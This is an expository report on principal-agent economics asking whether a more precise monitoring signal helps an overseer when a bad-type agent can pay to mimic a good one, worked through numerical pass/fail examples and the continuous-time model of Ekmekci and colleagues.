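# Does Clearer Monitoring Always Help the Overseer of a Strategic Agent?

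## What the overseer sees, wants and can do

Much of economic life involves one party watching another and deciding whether to keep dealing with them, as investors do with start-ups, voters with politicians, and managers with workers. Economists call the watcher the principal and the one being watched the agent. In the cases below, the principal's main power is to keep or remove the agent, so we use the plainer word "overseer". She never sees him perfectly, because results depend partly on luck and measurements contain errors. He knows she is watching and can influence what she will see. The question is whether, under these conditions, reducing the noise always makes her better off.

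*Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) begins with the example of an investor who has funded a start-up. The founders know better than she does whether the project can succeed, and they want the funding to continue even if it can't. She periodically receives performance reports, covering things like subscriber growth, patents and user reviews, which the founders can inflate. A ride-share platform, for instance, can raise its user numbers with special promotions. The paper also cites Luckin Coffee and Theranos, which were both investigated for fabricating performance data.

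Suppose this investor could get a sharper measure of user growth, free of seasonal swings and counting errors. She should take it if the founders won't change their behavior in response. But the blurred measure lets founders of a hopeless project blame a weak quarter on bad luck. This room for excuses is strategic ambiguity. Without it, those founders may start paying for higher growth numbers instead.

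### The parts of the problem

The agent's *type* is a fixed fact about him that he knows and the overseer does not. Two types are enough to begin with: a good type, whom she wants to keep, and a bad type, whom she would remove if she could recognise him. "Good" and "bad" are not moral judgements here, since a start-up run by honest people can be a bad type because it has no future. The overseer's *belief*, p, is the probability she currently assigns to the agent being the bad type, and the agent's *reputation* is 1 − p.

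A *hidden action* is something the agent does that the overseer can't see. The most important one here is *mimicry*, where a bad type spends resources to produce the results of a good one. Forssbæck and Oxelheim (2014), in *The Multi-Faceted Concept of Transparency*, follow the economist Joseph Stiglitz in separating ignorance about characteristics, which leads people to pick the wrong partner, from ignorance about behaviour, which lets a partner misbehave once picked. Our overseer faces both and can't deal with them separately, because she cares about the type but observes only a *signal*, such as the quarterly report, that depends on type, action and luck together. The signal's *precision* is high when luck has little effect on it.

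Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a signal should move the investor's belief. She multiplies her starting odds that the start-up is bad by the probability of the signal from a bad start-up divided by its probability from a good one. Suppose she starts with a belief of p = 0.4 that the start-up is bad, which is odds of 4 to 6. A good start-up has a strong quarter 80% of the time, and a bad one that does not manipulate its numbers has one 20% of the time. After a strong quarter, the odds that the start-up is bad fall to 4 × 20 against 6 × 80, or 1 to 6, which is a belief of about 0.14. After a weak quarter, they rise to 8 to 3, or about 0.73. Strong quarters come 56% of the time and weak ones 44%, so the weighted average of the two beliefs is 0.4, the same as her starting belief. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) explains why this must hold for any signal. If the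 investor expected, on average, to think worse of the founders after reading the report, she should think worse of them already.

The 20% in that calculation is an assumption about behaviour. If the investor thinks that bad start-ups also buy enough growth to have strong quarters 80% of the time, the same strong quarter leaves her belief at 0.4. So how she reads a report depends on what she expects the agent to do, and what is worth doing for him depends on how she will read it. Economists resolve this circularity with the idea of *equilibrium*, in which the agent's plan is the best he can do given hers, her plan is the best she can do given her beliefs, and her beliefs follow from Bayes' rule applied to what he really does. She knows how much mimicry to expect from a bad type, though not whether she is facing one. She may therefore be unlucky, but he does not systematically fool her.

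Players discount future payoffs. A player with *discount rate* r values a payoff of 1 that arrives after t years at e^(−rt) today, so a low rate means a patient player. At a rate of 0.05, a payoff ten years away keeps about 61% of its value; at 0.5, it keeps less than 1%. Patience matters for both players because a mimicking agent gives up some payoff now for a reputation he benefits from later, and an overseer who waits for more evidence delays the gain from removing a bad type.

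### Three things called transparency

People who argue about transparency often mean different things by it. Heald (2022), in *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*, sorts the meanings by who is looking at whom, and some arguments for secrecy apply in one direction but not another.

The overseer may observe the agent, as in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005), which defines transparency as the principal's ability to observe the agent's behavior and its consequences.

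The agent may also be able to see the overseer's rules. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies schemes that keep the agent unsure how the overseer will weigh the things she measures. The paper gives many examples of gaming by agents who knew the weights. When the magazine U.S. News published the formula behind its law school rankings, schools cut their full-time intake to raise median test scores and created jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment figure. The paper's remedy is to choose at random between two pay formulas, so that a risk-averse agent who can't tell which task will pay better works at both. Such a scheme limits what the agent knows about the rules, but the overseer may still see the results perfectly well.

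Finally, outsiders may see the same information as the overseer. Shareholders may prefer that their company keep quiet about know-how it can't patent, because competitors would read the disclosure too. Forssbæck and Oxelheim give the similar case of a firm whose openness reassures investors but also helps rivals. Prat calls this the third-party rationale for secrecy and contrasts it with an agency rationale, where the overseer gains from seeing less purely because of how this affects the agent's incentives. This report covers only the agency rationale.

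These can vary independently. For example, an investor might get exact figures under a confidentiality agreement and never tell the founders what growth rate would make her pull out. Below, transparency means only how precisely the overseer sees the agent.

### Two benchmarks

To judge whether a signal helps, we need to know what the overseer could get without it and what she could get if she knew everything. Let removing a bad type be worth +1 to her and removing a good type −1, both measured relative to keeping either type, which is worth 0 by convention. Her initial belief is p = 0.4.

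If she has to decide on that belief alone, removal brings 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average. Keeping the agent brings 0, so she keeps it, and 0 is her *no-information value*. With these payoffs, removal is better than keeping the agent only when p is above one half.

Now suppose she learns the agent's type at once. With probability 0.4 the type is bad, so she removes him and gains 1. Otherwise she keeps him and gets 0. Her *full-information value* is therefore 0.4.

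Any monitoring arrangement gives the overseer between 0 and 0.4, the two benchmarks. She can't get more than 0.4, because no signal is more informative than the truth, and she can always get at least 0 by keeping the agent whatever the signal. The gap between the benchmarks depends on her initial belief, p. At p = 0.05, perfect knowledge would add only 0.05, since she would keep the agent anyway and be right 95% of the time. The gap is largest at p = 0.5, where her initial guess is least likely to be right. Delay also narrows the gap. At a discount rate of 0.1, learning the truth after five years is worth about 0.24 today instead of 0.4.

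### What a clearer signal is worth if the agent stands still

The statistician David Blackwell settled the question in the early 1950s for an agent whose behaviour is fixed. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell 1951) compares pairs of "experiments", meaning procedures whose results have odds that depend on an unknown fact. It uses a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment is more informative than another if, for any decision, a decision-maker can achieve with the first every pattern of expected losses she can achieve with the second.

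Blackwell proved that this holds whenever the second experiment is a blurred version of the first, meaning that one could produce its results by randomly scrambling the first experiment's results, without any further look at the truth. When the unknown fact has only two possible values, as with a good or bad type, he also proved the converse, that the less informative experiment is a blurred version of the more informative one. Sherman and Stein showed the general equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) then gave a new proof and removed that restriction.

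Only the easy half of the theorem matters here, which is that the overseer can do at least as well with a sharp signal as with a blurred one. She can blur the sharp signal herself, randomizing if necessary, and then follow the plan she would have used with the blurred one. Each type of agent then faces the same chances of removal, so her expected payoff is the same. If she finds a better use for the sharp signal, her payoff rises. When the sharp signal is just the blurred one plus some extra detail, she can ignore the detail and doesn't need to randomize.

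A pass/fail test with accuracy q, between one half and 1, illustrates the theorem. A good type passes with probability q and a bad type with probability 1 − q. If the overseer removes the agent when he fails, she removes a bad type and gains 1 with probability 0.4 × q, and she removes a good type and loses 1 with probability 0.6 × (1 − q). Her expected payoff is q − 0.6. When that is negative, she ignores the test and gets 0.

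| Accuracy q | Belief after a fail | Belief after a pass | Value to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.1 |
| 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.4 |

The test's value stays flat at first as its accuracy q rises, but it never falls, and at q = 1 it reaches the full-information value. At an accuracy of 0.55, a fail moves the overseer's belief from 0.40 to 0.45, but she would still keep the agent at 0.45, so the result doesn't change her decision. Liang makes the general point that a signal can move beliefs and still have no value for a particular decision. In Liang's worked example, the decision-maker starts at even odds, so there is no flat stretch and the test is worth q − 0.5.

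Here too, the overseer can use dice to make her test less accurate. If the test has accuracy 0.9 and she reverses each result with probability 1/8, the accuracy falls to 0.8 (0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8). She can therefore earn anything with the 0.9 test that she could have earned with a 0.8 test.

Not every pair of tests can be ranked this way. Suppose one test fails half the bad types and no good ones, while another fails every bad type and half the good ones. At p = 0.4 the first is worth 0.2 to the overseer and the second 0.1. At p = 0.6 the first is worth 0.3 and the second 0.4, so the ranking flips. Blackwell's condition for two-outcome tests is that the better test, starting from even odds, must move the belief at least as far in both directions. Raising q always meets this condition. Removing independent random error from a measured quantity also gives a more informative signal in Blackwell's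 sense, because anyone could add the error back. So if greater precision of this kind ever hurts an overseer, the reason can't be that she has traded one sort of information for another.

The guarantee also requires her to use the signal well. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that when a decision rule is not optimal, better data can do harm by moving beliefs into a range where the rule errs. For example, an overseer might remove the agent whenever her belief passes 0.42. With no test, her belief stays at 0.40, so she keeps the agent and gets 0. With a test of accuracy 0.55, she removes him after every fail and loses 0.05 on average. This loss comes from her own mistake, which she could correct by raising her threshold to one half.

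One more condition is that the agent's behaviour does not depend on the precision of the signal. Statistics usually takes this for granted, since a blood sample does not change when the microscope improves. In the pass/fail test, the bad type does nothing to avoid failing, so he fails with probability q whether q is 0.6 or 0.99. For the investor, the condition means that the founders of a bad start-up spend the same amount on inflating their user numbers whether she can measure growth exactly or barely at all. In *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, Si and Zhou (2026) study an institution that approves or rejects applicants on a noisy score. They include this condition in the benchmark, stating that higher precision always improves screening if nobody behaves strategically.

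## A first check: does precision give the agent a reason to change his behaviour?

Suppose the bad type in the pass/fail test can mimic a good type at a cost c, which raises his probability of passing from 1 − q to q. Staying is worth B to him. For instance, the founders of a hopeless start-up might spend c on promotions to get the strong quarter that keeps their funding coming. The agent decides before the result comes in, and the overseer never sees whether he mimicked. Her starting belief is still 0.4, and her payoffs are unchanged. She gets nothing from the mimicry itself, and she can't make a binding promise about how she will use the result.

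The test in this example is invented. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) covers a related problem, in which an inspector has to judge data that the inspected party may have manipulated to hide an illegal act.

### When mimicry pays

Suppose the overseer removes the agent after every fail. A passive bad type then keeps his place with probability 1 − q, and one who mimics keeps it with probability q. Mimicry therefore gains him (2q − 1)B, and he mimics if this exceeds c.

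The factor 2q − 1 can be read as a probability. A test of accuracy q is equivalent to one that, with probability 2q − 1, correctly reports whether the agent behaved like a good type, and otherwise tosses a fair coin. The coin determines 70% of the results at q = 0.65, but only 20% at q = 0.9. Mimicry cannot affect the coin's result, so a noisier test gives the bad type less reason to mimic.

If c is half of B, mimicry is worthwhile for the bad type only when 2q − 1 is above 0.5, so he stays passive up to an accuracy of 0.75. (At exactly 0.75 he is indifferent, and the example assumes he stays passive.) At each accuracy in this range, the test has the same value as before, reaching 0.15 at q = 0.75.

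*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) finds a similar limit in a richer model, where an overseer keeps an agent on probation and chooses from moment to moment how intensively to test him. A pass proves that the agent made an effort, and a fail proves that he didn't. The bad type stays idle as long as his cost of effort is at least the sum of two terms: the rate at which effort produces passes times his gain from passing, and the rate at which idleness produces fails times his loss from failing. Cetemen and Dilmé call this limit an information budget. If the overseer tests more intensively than it allows, the bad type starts to imitate the good one.

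### Why neither simple rule works above the threshold

Take q = 0.9 and suppose again that the overseer removes the agent after every fail. The bad type gains 0.8B by mimicking and gives up 0.5B, so he always mimics. Both types then fail 10% of the time, so a fail leaves the overseer's belief at 0.4, and at that belief she prefers to keep the agent. Removing him after every fail is therefore not her best response to the behaviour it causes.

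Suppose instead that she keeps the agent whatever the result. The bad type then has no reason to incur c and stays passive. But a fail would then raise her belief that he is bad to 0.86, and she should remove him, which rules out certain retention too.

The same reasoning applies at every accuracy strictly between 0.75 and 1. It also rules out any equilibrium without mimicry in that range. If the bad type were passive, removal after a fail would be worthwhile, and certain removal would make him want to mimic. Cetemen and Dilmé make the same argument about a strong test that leaves the overseer free to decide after seeing the result. A bad type can't always imitate in equilibrium, because a pass would then be worthless as evidence and nobody would pay for one. He can't always stay passive either, because a pass would then prove that an agent is good, and he would gladly pay to fake one. Certain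 mimicry is also impossible in equilibrium in the long relationship that Ekmekci and colleagues model. If the investor expected it, her belief would stop responding to the reports, and the founders would do better to save the cost of mimicking.

### Solving for the mixed equilibrium

The remaining possibility is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which the players randomize. A player will randomize only between equally good options. So the bad type must mimic with a probability that makes the overseer indifferent between removing and keeping the agent after a fail, and she must remove the agent with a probability that makes the bad type indifferent between mimicking and not.

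Call his probability of mimicry m. A bad type then fails with probability q − m(2q − 1), and a good type fails with probability 1 − q. After a fail, removal and retention are equally good for the overseer if bad and good types are equally common among those who fail:

0.4 × [q − m(2q − 1)] = 0.6 × (1 − q)

This gives m = [q − 1.5(1 − q)]/(2q − 1). At q = 0.9, m is 0.75/0.8, or 0.9375.

Let x be the probability that she removes the agent after a fail. Mimicry now gains the bad type only x(2q − 1)B, because she sometimes keeps the agent after a fail. Setting this equal to c gives x = c/((2q − 1)B), which at q = 0.9 is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. After a pass she always keeps the agent, since a pass can only lower her belief that he is bad.

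Of 2,000 agents, 800 are bad and 1,200 are good. Among the bad agents, 750 mimic and 75 of those fail, while the other 50 stay passive and 45 of those fail, so 120 bad agents fail in total. Of the good agents, 10% fail, which is also 120. The overseer removes 62.5% of the agents who fail, which means 75 bad agents and 75 good ones. Her gains and losses cancel, so the test is worth 0 to her, the same as no test.

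She does learn a little. Her belief goes to 0.5 after a fail and to about 0.39 after a pass. But neither result makes removal better than keeping the agent, so the information has no value for her decision.

Each founder can have a definite best choice, with no need to flip a coin, if the cost of mimicry differs very slightly from one bad start-up to the next and only the founders know their own cost. The 0.9375 is then the share of bad start-ups whose cost is low enough for them to mimic. Similarly, small private differences in how much investors dislike closing a good start-up can give each investor a definite best choice.

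| Accuracy q | Test's value if the bad type is always passive | Probability that a strategic bad type mimics | Probability of removal after a fail | Test's value if the bad type is strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.769 | 0.962 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.938 | 0.625 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.995 | 0.510 | 0 |

Raising the accuracy from 0.75 to 0.76 eliminates the test's value to the overseer, and further improvements don't restore it. At q = 1 every bad type mimics and nobody fails, so the test's value is 0 instead of the full-information value of 0.4.

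The bad type gains from the extra accuracy. His expected payoff rises from 0.25B at q = 0.75 to about 0.44B at q = 0.9, after subtracting what he loses by mimicking, because the overseer removes him much less often. The good type gains as well, keeping his place 94% of the time instead of 75%. Si and Zhou find something similar for their applicants. Once precision is high, increasing it further raises both the approval rate and the average applicant's payoff net of effort, under a mild condition on the noise, though the weakest applicants lose.

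How much accuracy the overseer can use depends on how hard mimicry is for the bad type (c) compared with how much he values staying (B). He stays passive up to q = (1 + c/B)/2. If c is as large as B, he never mimics, and a better test is never worse for her. If c is less than B/5, the threshold is below 0.6, where the test is not yet accurate enough to be useful, so no level of accuracy helps her. In between, the highest value she can get by choosing q is c/(2B) − 0.1, which rises linearly with c.

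Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, reach the same two extremes when the tester can choose any test. One of their examples is vehicle emissions, where manufacturers have installed software that makes a car run cleaner under test conditions. When such falsification is free, no test gives the regulator more than her no-information payoff. When it is expensive enough, a well-designed test gives her the full-information payoff. The result for free falsification means that the problem in the pass/fail example doesn't come from a poor choice of test.

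### The two opposing effects

If the agent's behaviour stays fixed, greater precision helps the overseer learn, because fewer results depend on luck. But it also makes the agent surer of how his behaviour will affect the result. At low precision, a bad type could take his chances, since he might pass without mimicry and might fail even if he paid for it. At high precision, he can count on failing if he does nothing and on passing if he pays.

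In the example, the gap between the types' chances of failing is (2q − 1)(1 − m). Precision raises 2q − 1, and mimicry lowers 1 − m. The gap is 0.5 at q = 0.75, 0.12 at q = 0.76 and only 0.05 at q = 0.9, because the second factor shrinks much faster than the first grows. Ekmekci and colleagues find the same kind of product in their model. There, the investor's belief moves at a speed proportional to ψ(1 − a), where ψ is the signal-to-noise ratio and a is the intensity of mimicry. They call the influence of ψ the direct effect and that of a the equilibrium effect.

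The overseer can't solve this problem by blurring the test herself, as in Blackwell's theorem. With the 0.9 test, she could reverse each result with probability 3/16, which would reduce the accuracy to 0.75. If the bad type believed she would do this, he would stay passive and she would get 0.15. But once he has stayed passive, she would get 0.3 by using the original result instead. He can foresee this, so he mimics. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, because it requires his behaviour to be fixed. A binding promise to use only the blurred result would remove the problem.

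Information can hurt the player who receives it in many other games. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of games with a first-mover advantage, where the second player is worse off for seeing the first player's move. It also proves that almost every game allows some small change that gives a player more information and a lower payoff, unless the allowed changes are restricted. This doesn't show whether a particular improvement does harm. Raising q, for example, helps until q reaches 0.75.

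The same rise and fall occurs in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020), where a player can buy a chance of learning what her opponent has chosen. In one of the games, a small chance of learning the opponent's choice raises her payoff. Once that chance passes a threshold, the opponent switches to a safer strategy to avoid being exploited, and she ends up worse off. Neither player has a hidden type, so the reversal doesn't depend on the distinction between good and bad agents.

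### What is special to the example

The test's value drops suddenly at q = 0.75 because every bad type has the same ratio c/B. Suppose instead that the ratio is spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 across bad types, and each knows his own. The types with the lowest ratios start mimicking at q = 0.7, where the test is worth 0.1. By q = 0.75, half of the bad types mimic and the test is worth only 0.05. Its value reaches 0 just above q = 0.78. The decline is now gradual, but it starts earlier, and the overseer never gets the 0.15 she could have had when all bad types shared the same ratio.

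The value also needn't stay at 0. If c/B is again 0.5 but one in four bad types cannot mimic at all, the rest start mimicking just above q = 0.75, and the value falls from 0.15 to almost nothing. It then rises, because a more accurate test catches more of the bad types who can't mimic and removes fewer good types by mistake. The value is 0.06 at q = 0.9 and approaches 0.1 as q approaches 1.

Si and Zhou consider a case with many types of applicant, each of whom chooses only whether to make an effort. Quality is uniformly distributed from 5 to 15, and the institution wants only applicants above 11. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant, and the cost of effort is 8 divided by quality. As the noise disappears, everyone above 8 makes the effort, including the unsuitable applicants between 8 and 11. The institution's payoff is then about 0.35 per applicant, compared with 0.8 if it could see quality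 directly and 0 if it had no test and rejected everyone. Near-perfect precision is therefore much better than no test, although their simulations show that somewhat less precision would be better still.

The assumption of one decision and two possible results also matters. An investor who receives reports for years can wait for more evidence, and the value of staying to the founders depends on how heavily they discount the future. An employer whose weak worker mimics a strong one by working harder may welcome the extra work. These differences change the size of the two effects, and sometimes which is larger.

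When approval depends on meeting a standard, precision makes effort more certain to win approval, so it gives agents just below the margin a reason to switch from doing little to doing a lot. Si and Zhou argue that this switch makes precision harmful, and they support the claim with a case where the switch is missing. In that case, the agent cares about his estimated quality on a continuous scale, with no standard to meet. Higher precision makes every type inflate his signal more, but all types inflate it by the same amount. The overseer can subtract that amount, so her estimates become more informative as precision rises. Finding that the agent responds to a clearer signal is therefore not enough to show harm, because the response must also make the bad type look more like the good one.

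## Working out how the agent behaves in a long relationship

In the pass/fail test, the bad type has one chance to mimic. Bad founders who report to an investor for years can mimic a little or a lot, stop, and start again, and one weak month need not end their funding. How much they should mimic at any moment depends on what the investor already thinks of them.

Ekmekci and colleagues published their model of this problem in the *American Economic Review* in 2022. Time in the model is continuous, so the agent can adjust his behaviour and the overseer can update her belief at any moment.

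### The signal, the payoffs and the chances to remove

The signal X is a running total, such as the number of users a start-up has gained so far. Over a very short time dt, it changes by

dX = μa dt + σ dB

Here μa dt is steady growth and σ dB is luck. B is a *Brownian motion*, the standard model of random shocks that pile up over time. After t years the shocks have an average of zero and a standard deviation of √t, and σ sets their size. (The paper leaves the unit of time open, but years make the numbers easy to read.)

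A good type always has a = 1, so his signal grows by μ a year on average. A bad type chooses a, his *intensity of mimicry*, anywhere between 0 and 1. His signal doesn't grow on average if he chooses 0, and nobody could tell his reports from a good type's if he chooses 1.

The signal-to-noise ratio is ψ = μ/σ. If ψ is 1.5, the totals of a good type and a passive bad type differ on average by 1.5 standard deviations of the noise after one year. After four years they differ by 3 standard deviations, because the average gap grows in proportion to time, while the standard deviation of the noise grows with the square root of time. A patient enough overseer would therefore identify any bad type who never mimicked the good type.

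While the relationship lasts, the bad type earns u a year, plus c a year if he does not mimic. If he mimics at intensity a, he earns u + (1 − a)c a year. Once removed, he earns 0. Since u is positive, he would rather stay and mimic at full intensity than be removed.

The overseer can remove the agent only when a chance to do so arrives, which happens at random at rate λ. With λ = 2, she gets two chances a year on average. At each one, she either removes him for good or lets the chance pass. Her payoffs have the same form as in the pass/fail test.

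### What the assumptions do

The overseer learns from the signal but earns nothing from it. If founders buy a thousand extra users with a promotion, the investor may think better of them, but she earns nothing from those users. Ekmekci and colleagues justify this assumption for venture capital by arguing that the investor's return depends mostly on whether the project is viable and little on its early figures. Under it, mimicry can affect her only by hiding the agent's type. Cetemen and Dilmé make the same assumption about an overseer who runs a probation, although she can choose her test, unlike the investor here, who cannot choose the signal.

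The paper shows that an investor who receives payoffs only on removal makes the same decisions as one who, more naturally, spends money while she waits. Suppose she pays 0.5 a year to fund the start-up and discounts the future at 0.25. At some random date, four years away on average, everyone learns what the project is worth, which is 4 if it is good and nothing if it is bad, and the relationship ends. The chance of 0.25 a year that this happens works like extra discounting, so her effective rate is 0.5. Funding a project she knew to be bad would cost her 0.5/0.5 = 1 in present value, so removing it gains her 1. A project she knew to be good would cost the same 1 but return 0.25 × 4/0.5 = 2, so removing it loses her 1. These are the payoffs of +1 and −1 in the paper's main example. The example's discount rate of 0.5 is also less extreme than it looks, because part of it is the chance that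 everyone learns the project's worth.

The good type has no decision to make, so the analysis focuses on the bad type. If the good type could choose his own growth at no cost, the equilibrium described below would still exist, but so would others. For example, both types could produce no growth while the overseer ignored the signal.

The random chances to remove the agent represent occasional board meetings, or the time an investor needs to find a buyer for her shares. They also matter technically, because if the overseer could act at once, a bad type whose reputation had just become too poor would expect removal in the next instant whatever he did, and the theory would not determine how he behaves at that point.

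Finally, the paper solves for a *Markov equilibrium*, in which both players' decisions depend only on the overseer's current belief p. A founder at p = 0.5 behaves the same way whether they have just recovered from a scandal or just lost a good reputation. This excludes arrangements where the players reward or punish each other for events long past.

### How the belief moves

Suppose the investor expects a bad start-up to mimic at intensity a. She then expects the signal to grow at μ if the start-up is good and at μa if it is bad. Given her belief p that it is bad, the average growth she expects is μ(1 − p + pa). She lowers p when the signal grows faster than this and raises it when the signal grows more slowly.

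The strength of her reaction depends on how differently the two types should perform. The gap in their average growth is μ(1 − a), which is ψ(1 − a) when measured against the noise. It also depends on how unsure she is, because someone who is almost certain hardly changes her mind. Bayes' rule measures this by p(1 − p), which is largest at one half. The *volatility* of her belief, meaning the size of its random movements, is the product:

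ψ(1 − a)p(1 − p)

Suppose ψ = 1.5, p = 0.5, and a month's figures are one standard deviation better than she expected. Her belief falls from 0.5 to about 0.39 if she expects no mimicry, but only to about 0.46 if she expects a mimicry intensity of 0.64, because a bad start-up could then easily have produced the same figures.

The a in this formula is the amount of mimicry she expects, because she can't see the actual amount. If founders secretly mimic more than she expects, they raise the figures without changing how she reads them. In equilibrium her expectation is right, but founders have a reason to mimic because they could depart from it.

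She expects no trend in her own belief, for the reason Liang gives about any signal, but the agent knows his type and can predict which way her belief will drift on average. Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, in the *Online Appendix for “Learning from Manipulable Signals”*, measure this drift in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the agent is bad, the log-odds rise at an average rate of ½ψ²(1 − a)² a year, and if he is good, they fall at the same rate. With ψ = 1.5 and no mimicry, the rate is 1.125 a year, so p for a bad start-up rises from 0.1 to 0.195 in about eight months on average. Halving 1 − a makes the drift four times slower, because that term is squared.

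### Why the bad type never mimics fully

As explained above, founders would not fully mimic if the investor expected them to. Ekmekci and colleagues prove the stronger result that mimicry always stays below some fixed level less than 1. The investor's belief therefore never quite stops changing, and it can reach any value between 0 and 1.

The overseer's belief can reach any value. Suppose instead that it had a maximum. Once there, it could not rise. It could not fall either, because a belief with no trend can fall on some paths only if it rises on others. The belief would therefore stay constant, and a bad type would respond by no longer mimicking. That would make the signal informative again and cause the belief to move, which is a contradiction.

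### When the overseer removes the agent

The paper's Theorem 1 shows that there is exactly one Markov equilibrium. The paper's definition of Markov equilibrium requires the agent's mimicry to vary smoothly with the overseer's belief, and the theorem does not rule out other equilibria that lack this property. The overseer passes up every chance to remove the agent while her belief is below a cutoff p*, and removes the agent at the first chance she gets once her belief is above it.

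In the paper's example, both discount rates are 0.5, λ is 2, ψ is 1.5, u and c are both 1, and removal is worth +1 or −1. The cutoff is 0.565. If she could not learn more, she would remove the agent as soon as p passed 0.5. At 0.55, removal would bring her 0.1 on average, but she waits because better reports might keep her from removing a good start-up.

Such caution has a limit. At best, waiting would make her certain that the agent is bad, and she could act on that only at the next chance. With λ = 2 and a discount rate of 0.5, that prospect is worth 2/2.5 = 0.8. Above p = 0.9, removal is worth more than 0.8 on average, so she can't gain by letting a chance go. The cutoff must therefore lie between 0.5 and 0.9.

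The overseer's cutoff is near the bottom of this range because of mimicry. She expects to learn less by waiting when the bad type may mimic, so she gives up on the agent sooner. If the bad type never mimicked, the same equations would give a cutoff of about 0.67.

### Why mimicry rises and then falls

An agent who discounts the future heavily never mimics, because saving c today is worth more to him than any reputation he could gain. A more patient agent doesn't mimic while his reputation is very good. He mimics more as it worsens, up to the overseer's cutoff, and then less until he stops. In the example, he starts at p = 0.195, peaks at 0.565 and stops at 0.633. The paper gives these three beliefs, and the other figures in the table come from its formulas.

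| Belief p that the agent is bad | Bad type's mimicry a | Volatility of the belief | Present value of staying to the bad type | Expected performance, as a share of μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.14 | 2.97 | 0.90 |
| 0.195 | 0 | 0.24 | 2.67 | 0.81 |
| 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 2.24 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 0.82 |
| 0.565 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 1.26 | 0.91 |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 1.09 | 0.61 |
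| 0.633 | 0 | 0.35 | 1.01 | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.20 |

The hump follows from comparing the cost and benefit to the bad type of mimicking a little more. Each unit of intensity costs him c a year at every belief.

The benefit comes in steps. One more unit of mimicry raises the signal's growth by ψ standard deviations a year. The overseer's log-odds react to each standard deviation with strength ψ(1 − a). So extra mimicry pushes the log-odds down at a rate of ψ²(1 − a) a year. How much that is worth to him depends on S, the amount by which the present value of his future payoffs drops when the log-odds rise by one unit. Wherever he mimics at all, cost and benefit must be equal:

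c = ψ²(1 − a) × S

If the benefit were larger, the agent would mimic fully, and if it were smaller, he would not mimic. Neither behavior can be an equilibrium in this range of beliefs.

The equation determines a. Since c and ψ are fixed, 1 − a must be small where S is large, so the agent must mimic most where it has most to lose from a slightly worse reputation. In the example, S is 0.44 at the belief of 0.195, and 2.25 × 0.44 is 1, which just covers the cost of mimicry with a = 0. At the cutoff, S is about 2.67, six times as large. The overseer's reaction to the signal must therefore be only a sixth as strong as without mimicry, so a must be about 0.83.

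In the pass/fail test, the overseer kept the bad type indifferent by removing only some of the agents who failed. Here she always removes the agent above the cutoff and never below it. The bad type is indifferent because she expects mimicry and so is less impressed by good figures. Producing them then gains him no more than he gives up. If she expected less mimicry, good figures would impress her more, and he would want to produce more of them.

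On the left half of the hump, a bad start-up's reputation is still good. At p = 0.1, removal is a long way off. A slightly better reputation would postpone it, but the founders discount that distant gain, so they don't mimic. They collect u + c and let the belief drift against them. As the belief approaches the cutoff, the same small change in reputation has more effect on how soon they could lose their funding, and S grows. Ekmekci and colleagues call the resulting rise in mimicry the "scramble-to-rescue" effect.

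The scramble slows the investor's learning but can't stop it. At the cutoff, 1 − a is about 1/6, so the log-odds that the start-up is bad rise on average only 1/36 as fast as they would if the start-up were passive.

On the right half of the hump, the founders expect to lose their funding at the investor's next chance. That may still be months away, and a few good reports could bring her belief back below the cutoff before then. Just above the cutoff, this is realistic enough that they keep giving up the extra c to mimic. Further up, they would need a long run of luck. The present value of staying is then close to 0.8, which is what they would get by never mimicking and leaving at the next chance. Since mimicking can gain them so little, they stop and take the extra c until the funding ends.

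The right side is much steeper than the left in this example, with mimicry falling from 0.83 to zero between p = 0.565 and p = 0.633. If the investor had more frequent chances to remove the agent, there would be less time for a recovery and the right side would be steeper still. In the limit where the investor can act almost at once, mimicry drops straight to zero at the cutoff.

The overseer's payoffs determine the hump's position but not its height. The online appendix shows that if she moves her cutoff, the agent can shift his plan by the same distance in log-odds and face the same prospects as before. In the example, he starts mimicking when the odds that he is bad reach about 0.19 times the odds at the cutoff, and stops at about 1.33 times. If a more serious mistake made her more cautious and raised her cutoff to 0.8, he would mimic later, when the probability that he is bad is between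 roughly 0.43 and 0.84, but the peak would still be 0.83.

### How impatient the agent must be to stay passive

Comparing cost and benefit also gives the discount rate that separates an agent who never mimics from one who does. Suppose the overseer expects no mimicry. The agent is then most tempted to mimic at the cutoff. If a unit of mimicry brings less than c there, the agent stays passive everywhere and the overseer's expectation is correct.

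With the example's numbers, a unit of mimicry at the cutoff would cost 1 and yield a benefit of about 2.07, so a passive bad type would want to change his plan. A less patient agent values his future in the relationship less, so the benefit falls to about 1.35 at a discount rate of 1 and about 0.75 at a rate of 2, where it no longer covers the cost.

Ekmekci and colleagues turn this check into an equation for the critical rate r*:

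r*[√(1 + 8r*/ψ²) + √(1 + 8(r* + λ)/ψ²)] + λ[√(1 + 8r*/ψ²) + 1] = 4λ(u/c + 1)

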